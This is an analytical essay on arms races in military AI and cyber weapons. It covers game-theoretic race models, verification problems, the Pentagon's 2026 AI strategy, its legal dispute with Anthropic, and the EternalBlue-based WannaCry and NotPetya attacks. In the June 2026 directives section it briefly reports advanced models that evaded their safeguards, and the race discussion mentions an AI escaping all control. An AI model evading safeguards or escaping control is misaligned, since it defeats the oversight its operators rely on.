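# Arms races in AI and cyber conflict: the case for and against binding restraint

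## Arms races, restraint and verification

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up a military capability mainly in response to each other, and faster than they otherwise would. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments, scientists and campaigners now also apply the term to military artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber weapons. Armed forces use AI to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and advise commanders. Cyber weapons are software that breaks into an opponent's computers to disrupt or damage them. Many people who see a race in these technologies want agreements that are binding under international law. Others think such agreements would fail, or would restrain only the states that keep their word.

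Whether there is an arms race in military AI depends on how the term is defined. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no such race was under way. He used a 1979 definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who limited the term to rivals whose military budgets grow abnormally fast under pressure from each other. Wallace set the threshold at more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, compared with a historical norm of 4 or 5 per cent. American military research on AI came to about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez,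 Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent.

Spending on that scale could double in a year and add only about one percentage point to total budget growth. But software is cheap, so budgets are a poor measure of it. Two states could push each other into fielding AI or cyber weapons too early without a noticeable rise in either budget. Scharre accepts this and prefers another name for the situation.

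### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states then respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off German trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought the British were half right but overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

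Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how one side reasoned about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building, but it left out the fourth possibility, that neither country would build.

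With that possibility restored, the choice looks much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table ranks each state's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's number first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state A expects state B to hold back, arming gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to arm, arming gives A 2 instead of 1. A therefore arms in either case, and B does the same for the same reason. Each ends up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. If the game is played only once, inspection doesn't change this result, because even a state with perfect proof of the other's restraint would do better to arm.

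If each state prefers mutual restraint to a lead over the other, the arms race is a Stag Hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and still does best to arm if it expects the other to arm. If the numbers stand for amounts and not just rankings, A should hold back only when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If A is more vulnerable, so that holding back alone loses it 2 points instead of earning it 1, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Jervis regards this fear of holding back alone as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. Inspection helps because it raises each side's confidence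 in the other's restraint without requiring either to change its goals. Inspectors cannot determine what a rival will want in ten years, but they can give warning.

Verification also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma when rivals meet repeatedly, as real ones do. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) ties cooperation in repeated games to reciprocity and to each state's ability to tell cooperation from defection. The speed of detection matters too. Suppose each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it, and a state that discovers cheating arms permanently. Mutual restraint is then worth 30 points to each side over the long run. A cheat gets 4 points a round until the other side notices, and 2 a round after that. The cheat's total is 22 if the other side notices after one round, 29.4 if it notices after six, and 30.4 if it notices after seven, so cheating beats restraint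 only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven rounds.

Much of the disagreement over AI and cyber limits is about whether states face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. A state is in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it expects a decisive advantage from better AI, and in a Stag Hunt if it mainly fears falling behind. A state in a Stag Hunt may not know which game its rival is in.

### What states can restrict, and how firmly

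States can limit a weapon by agreeing not to develop it, not to possess it (or to hold no more than a set number), not to use it, or not to aim it at certain targets. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines covers development, possession and use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas covered only use, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Early rules on air warfare let states keep their bombers but prohibited attacks on undefended cities.

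Complete bans have a better record than partial ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts at arms control since antiquity and found that rules allowing a weapon for some purposes but not others, such as those for bombers and submarines, broke down in wartime. A complete ban such as "no gas" sets a limit that all sides can recognize.

For digital weapons, some specialists recommend nearly the opposite. Futter (2020), in *What does cyber arms control look like?*, doubts that states can limit cyber weapons themselves, because the weapons are so varied, specialised and secret, and suggests placing certain targets off limits. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), also favour managing behaviour over limiting capabilities, but concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A ban on possession draws the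 clearest line, but for software it is the hardest rule to verify. A rule about targets is easier to verify, but it resembles the rules that broke down in both world wars.

Commitments differ in strength as well. A political pledge is a public undertaking by leaders about what their own governments will do. A voluntary norm is an agreed standard of conduct for states in general. Neither creates a legal obligation, and a treaty does. (Weaker still are confidence-building measures such as hotlines, which help a state explain its actions and leave its forces as they are.)

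Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether restraint lasts. States broke treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, yet governments have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement formed in 1985 that restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is rough, since states probably save treaties for the weapons that worry them most, which are also the hardest to give up. A formal text does help the parties agree on what is prohibited.

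### What verification must deliver

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to keep an arms agreement. States rely instead on reciprocity, and each keeps the limit because the other would otherwise drop it. For that threat to be real, the parties need verification, a way to check on each other.

A binding agreement needs a way to detect violations and distinguish them from permitted activity. Detection must come within the response window, the time a state has to respond before the violator's gain becomes decisive. The injured state must also be able to respond, for example by restarting the same programme. If any of these conditions is missing, the agreement invites breakout, a secret or sudden return to the restricted activity to gain a lead.

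The length of the window depends as much on the weapon and a state's margin of safety as on the inspectors. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in the new weapon, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Better intelligence about Soviet laboratories would not have settled this disagreement.

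Formal inspection is not always necessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because states could watch each other build battleships. Where checking is expensive, it is limited by what states are willing to pay. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states will probably accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear arms while AI security remains a low priority, though this may change as the risks become more pressing.

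### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Missiles are large, factories build them one at a time, and a satellite may photograph them on their launchers. A program costs almost nothing to copy, and the copies fit on devices no inspector would find. The hardware does not reveal the software either. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. Even if inspectors examined the code, a state could install a different version across its whole force after they left, far faster than it could build more missiles.

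Some cyber weapons depend on a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, note that a state which demonstrates a real cyber weapon, even to allies, can expect the observers to upgrade their systems against it. Unlike a missile, a cyber weapon may therefore stop being effective once it has been inspected.

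Software is also usually dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so Vaynman and Volpe asked what makes dual use an obstacle to agreements. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have limited them repeatedly. States almost never agreed to limit technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian versions looked alike. Cyber weapons and recent drones belong to this group, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join them, partly because inspections would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

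Some parts of AI systems are visible. But an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, may look like a remotely piloted one from outside. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. States could also try to track the chips that large AI systems need.

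### The claims on each side

The case for binding restraint rests on four claims.

- Competition lowers safety standards. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns of a "race to the bottom" in which militaries field AI before they have finished testing it. Its example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that hurried militaries cut tests, and leaves open how much foreign rivals hurry them.
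- Weapons spread beyond control. Contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) weigh whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, would chiefly put destructive capabilities into many more hands. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add a reason to worry: nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure, while AI advances can come from small laboratories.
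- Speed raises the risk of escalation. Scharre compares automated warfare to automated trading, which has produced sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt a market, and nobody can halt a war in that way. Fujimoto and Benz point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be false, and was right.
- Rivals have limited arms before. Fujimoto and Benz rely on the agreements between Washington and Moscow, and Futter recalls that nuclear arms control did not look easy at the start either. The last of those treaties to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026.

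Sceptics answer with five of their own.

- Cheats gain over the honest. Borghard and Lonergan explain the lack of cyber arms control partly by governments' fear of finding themselves at a disadvantage when a cyber war breaks out.
- Compliance cannot be checked. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable. The Reagan administration said much the same of anti-satellite weapons in 1984, because spacecraft built for other missions could also destroy satellites.
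- Existing law is enough. Russia has long taken this position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict does already forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause needless suffering, though states have often added rules for particular weapons all the same.
- Limits weaken defence and deterrence. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, holds that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than fielding systems that match human intentions imperfectly, as Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports. An older version of the argument, which Fujimoto and Benz cite and reject, is that successful arms control can make war likelier by upsetting the balance of power.
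- Early definitions go out of date. Scharre and Lamberth, who favour limits on some military AI, make this point against hasty ones. The Hague declarations of 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas and did not mention canisters, which Germany used for some of its early gas attacks in the First World War. Their remedy is to define a ban by what a weapon is for, as states did with lasers intended to blind people permanently.

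## Whether racing lowers safety standards, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises the claim that competition lowers safety standards by modelling a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. A team can be a company or a state, and the same mathematics applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. The model's assumptions help show where the claim should hold.

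### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building the system. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

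Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ (the Greek letter delta). The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping to a safety level just below s − Δ. The laggard's payoff from overtaking is then about s − Δ, its chance of success. Its payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the loser. The laggard has nothing to gain by overtaking as long as

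s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would cut its own precautions and win. If it were any less safe, it would be taking risks for nothing. A lead of 0.2 gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff if it overtakes | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind |
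|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With enmity at 0.5, for example, the laggard could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of success. It would do equally well by letting the leader win, because the leader has a 40 per cent chance of success and the laggard values the leader's success half as much as its own.

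When all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

The enmity between Washington and Beijing can't be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 80 per cent in the table comes from arithmetic alone, so these numbers are not forecasts. The useful part is the ratio. A state with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for testing, and can give up more if it doesn't regard the other side's success as a calamity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between rivals and merging their projects.

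### What rivals know about each other

Inspection supports restraint by showing each state what the other has, but in a race already under way, that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. It is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions only if it is weak, whereas even a strong team must cut them to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind.

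This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity, as in the earlier model.

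Danger generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners helps little when luck decides most of the outcome. Openness can raise or lower the danger, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but may slash their precautions when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, with the switch at a decisiveness of m = 6 in their main illustration. They also find that races are riskier still when the loser runs dangerous tests of its own, because a cautious state bears all of the lost speed but shares the benefit with its rival.

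It is a matter of judgement where military AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for something that works. By that standard, competing to make yearly improvements to a drone's targeting software would be more dangerous than competing to find an entirely new kind of AI, given the same level of enmity.

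Other models treat the lead differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. When enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, whereas the simple ratio implies that it makes the race safer. This makes the advice to "stay well ahead and be careful" less reliable than it seems.

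The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are clearer evidence that states sped up than that they cut precautions. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The mistake about Soviet capability was expensive, but the case doesn't show whether anyone built the missiles less safely.

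The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, comes closer. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists studied this risk, the one that most concerned them, and found it improbable. The project went ahead, though Teller and some colleagues stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. American officials were also unsure how close Germany was to building its own bomb.

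### Three objections

Scharre, who thinks spending on military AI is too low for an arms race, told Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the side whose armed forces can absorb the technology. Armed forces mostly buy AI that companies have already built, so the model should focus on the safety decision they make themselves, which is how much to test the AI before using it. Scharre thinks competition can still corrupt that decision, so the concern about safety applies even if there is no arms race.

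A stronger challenge is that AI has no finish line, whereas the model assumes a single prize for whoever arrives first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for anyone to keep a lasting lead. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machinery have lasted decades, but those depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. If a lead in AI lasts only months, a state loses little by coming second, and a sensible one would accept a low e and take its time.

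Arbel and Tokson don't find this reassuring, because governments act on what they believe. A leader convinced that the race has a winner will behave as though e were close to 1. That sets off a security dilemma, in which rivals start racing in response and their reaction seems to confirm the leader's belief.

Militaries also have a selfish reason to keep their weapons safe, since a weapon that fails or attacks the wrong target endangers the force that carries it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that militaries want systems they can trust and forces they can control. Equipment built to military specifications is often sturdier than the commercial equivalent. The race model understates this restraint because it treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, which may be right for an engineered germ or an AI that escapes all control but is wrong for a faulty missile.

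The formula can account for this difference. Suppose a state gets d instead of 0 when its rival's system fails, but still gets 0 when its own fails. The laggard then has more reason to hold back and let the leader take the risk. The same steps as before give a safety level of (Δ + d)/(e + d). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2, enmity (e) of 1 and d of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.47. Self-interest helps a good deal here, but the leader still accepts a more than 50% chance of failure.

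It helps less when the harm falls on third parties. If a drone mistakes a bus for an army lorry, the people killed may be civilians, and the commanders who fielded the drone may still consider it a success. Militaries also tolerate more accidents among their own people than most employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths in the US forces. A slow bureaucracy doesn't guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, even though the programme took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment.

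### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth set out the American position on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum, the Department of War (2026) strategy for AI. (The Trump administration uses that name for the Department of Defense.) He calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future, once refers to "the AI arms race", and concludes that "speed wins". He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well what an AI system does matches what people intend. He does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

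The strategy sets deadlines and incentives. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do so becomes a primary criterion for buying a model. Seven showcase projects have six months to produce a first demonstration. One, called Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology innovators to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another covers AI agents that help with work from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The AI office must report every month on how quickly the projects deploy, and it ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. The unclassified text does not require a comparable count of errors or accidents.

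The most direct evidence on testing is a passage headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers". Hegseth wants to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may want to remove whatever delays tests, or he may regard the tests themselves as an obstacle. The word "other" favours the second reading, because it implies that everything listed before it also inhibits fielding. In the same passage, he tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute.

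Hegseth also wants models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

There is a reasonable case for some of this. Hegseth argues that models are steadily becoming more robust. If so, a force that keeps an old model for two years while it tests a new one also takes a risk. Frequent trials by a system's future users can expose faults that a laboratory would miss. He also orders a modular design so that the armed forces can replace components quickly, which should make it easier to remove a bad one. But none of these points is a reason to think that a model is safest to field within 30 days of its release.

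The memorandum fits the race model in that Hegseth treats precautions as slowing work down and accepts more risk because of rivals. It fits less well in another respect. Hegseth writes that the United States already leads its adversaries and must build on that lead, whereas in the simple model a competitor with a large lead would give up part of it for safety. His position makes sense in the model only if losing would be close to a disaster, so that even a good lead is small by comparison.

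He may also want to speed up the Pentagon itself. Much of the text is directed at the department's own procedures, which he calls vestiges of older technology and older ways of war. Scharre described the same impulse in 2021, writing that officials who are trying to hurry a

slow department talk about falling behind and are reluctant to call the technology immature. Scharre urged governments to avoid the phrase "AI arms race" because it may encourage other states to skimp on testing.

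The memorandum is evidence about only one side. On the Chinese side, Scharre cites military scholars who have speculated about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. One of them, Chen Hanghui, was affiliated with the army's command college in Nanjing. Such theorising about future war falls well short of an order to field weapons sooner or test them less. The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones, but this was a forecast by a rival. If each government assumes the other is careless, both have a reason to hurry, whether or not the assumption is true.

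### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted use led to an open break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

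In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

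Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two statutes.

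The Pentagon's central principle is that elected leaders and their commanders decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier's terms of service shouldn't override them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also gave practical reasons. He wrote that models are vulnerable to manipulation and that a hostile supplier might disable one or change its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it for permission when it needed an exception, which in his view gave the company an approval role in operations. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation while fighting was under way. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

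On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond the statute before her, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. Anthropic had shown, without being contradicted, that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael was also still negotiating on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

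On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in a case about the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow its products in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many constraints could shut down without warning and cause an important operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

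The rulings differ partly because of how the judges read the two laws. Lin looked for an adversary intent on sabotage. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the appeals majority read "otherwise manipulate" in its statute to include arranging or controlling a product, so the law depends on what a company does, regardless of its reasons. Anthropic argues that this reading would extend a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor.

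Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, so neither side had finally won.

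Both sides appealed to reliability, although neither ruling depended on whether Claude is good enough to control a weapon. Anthropic refused one use because the model might fail, and the Pentagon objected to the refusal because a restricted model might also fail. At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable such models are, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test every supplier's product thoroughly rather than to single out the supplier that warned about it.

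In the dispute, Lin gave weight to the evaluations that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, because those checks could reveal hidden biases or sabotage. The January memorandum's rule that new models enter service within 30 days of release shortens the time for such checks, even though the Pentagon says it fears tampering.

The race model also leaves out the competition in this episode between American firms for an American customer. A government can replace a cautious supplier with another. By June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, with OpenAI and Google's Gemini among the replacements. When several companies want the same contracts, one company's refusal may change who supplies the model without changing how the armed forces use it.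 Rivalry with China may explain the Pentagon's hurry, but Hegseth's stated objections at the February meeting were about vetoes and other vendors.

### The directives of June 2026

Five months after the memorandum, the White House asked for more caution. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives. An executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary system for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. A presidential memorandum of 6 June applies to the whole national security establishment. It repeats the call for rapid adoption but also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to ensure that AI systems are reliable and secure. Validation checks whether a system does the job its users need, and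 verification checks whether it meets its specification.

Klare attributes the change partly to advanced models that had evaded their safeguards. Another cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, which is so good at finding software flaws that officials feared what attackers could do with something similar. The quarrel with Anthropic also influenced the June memorandum, which prohibits unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of Americans. This covers some of what the company had asked for. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

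This is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. The US government tightened its testing rules within six months of calling tests a possible blocker, even though it still faced the same rival and had no treaty or promise from China. Evidence that the technology endangered the United States itself seems to have been enough, as the argument from self-interest predicts.

The directive's practical effect is less certain. The passage Klare quotes sets no minimum period or standard for tests, so a department in a hurry could satisfy it with a brief evaluation. Although the directive isn't a statute, a Pentagon board presumably cannot waive it. But a president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as issue one. Trump ended his predecessor's rules on advanced AI soon after taking office in January 2025.

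### Haste and documented harm

Combat is the best place to look for consequences. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Human approval does little to rule out haste, because a person who approves targets from a list has real control only with the time and information to reject some of them. Judging the tools would require knowing how often they were wrong, how often operators overruled them, and what testing they went through before use.

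There is better evidence that war itself pushes armed forces to hand decisions to machines. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Each side has an immediate military reason to use them and might have moved more slowly in peacetime. Outside the military, Scharre suggests that competition between companies to reach the market first may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

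No one in this debate has documented a harm from military AI and traced it to haste. Scharre, Klare, and Arbel and Tokson all worry about hurried adoption, but none cites a case in which investigators linked it to a death or a failed operation. They had good reason to mention one if they knew of it. The lack of an example is weaker evidence about the fighting in 2026, because Scharre wrote five years earlier and armed forces control most of the records that would show what went wrong.

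Such a case would be hard to prove. Investigators would have to identify a test that officials skipped or shortened, show that it would have caught the fault, and show that fear of a rival was the reason. The inquiries into the V-22 aircraft established most of this, but the pressure they found came from a funding deadline. Weak testing of AI also predates Hegseth's 2026 message to the Pentagon that speed wins. In 2019 a RAND assessment ordered by Congress found the department's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

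## Cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets

Cyber operations have a longer record than military AI, and some cyber weapons have done great harm to bystanders. The most costly case began with a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret in order to exploit. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. According to the American and British governments, North Korea and Russia then used the tool in two attacks that spread around the world.

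### One flaw in 2017

Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used the tool, EternalBlue, for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw it exploited was too dangerous to keep. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to leak the agency's tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links those leaks to later demands for openness. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

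WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the repair. It locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines. Europol counted more than 200,000 affected computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses at $4 billion. A British researcher limited the damage by finding, within hours, a way to halt the program.

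NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the repair. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but it gave victims no way to recover their files. It soon spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and FedEx reported about $400 million at its European subsidiary. The White House estimated the total at more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired. The worldwide totals for both attacks are rough because most victims never published their losses.

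Flashpoint (2017), a security company, attributed the rapid spread of both programs to the Windows flaw. Microsoft's patch would have stopped WannaCry on most of the computers it hit. It would have done less against NotPetya, which also used stolen passwords to reach some patched computers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem because attackers can reuse EternalBlue, unlike a missile.

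### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret for spying and attack. It can't do both for long, because the repair also protects the rival's computers. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defending keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

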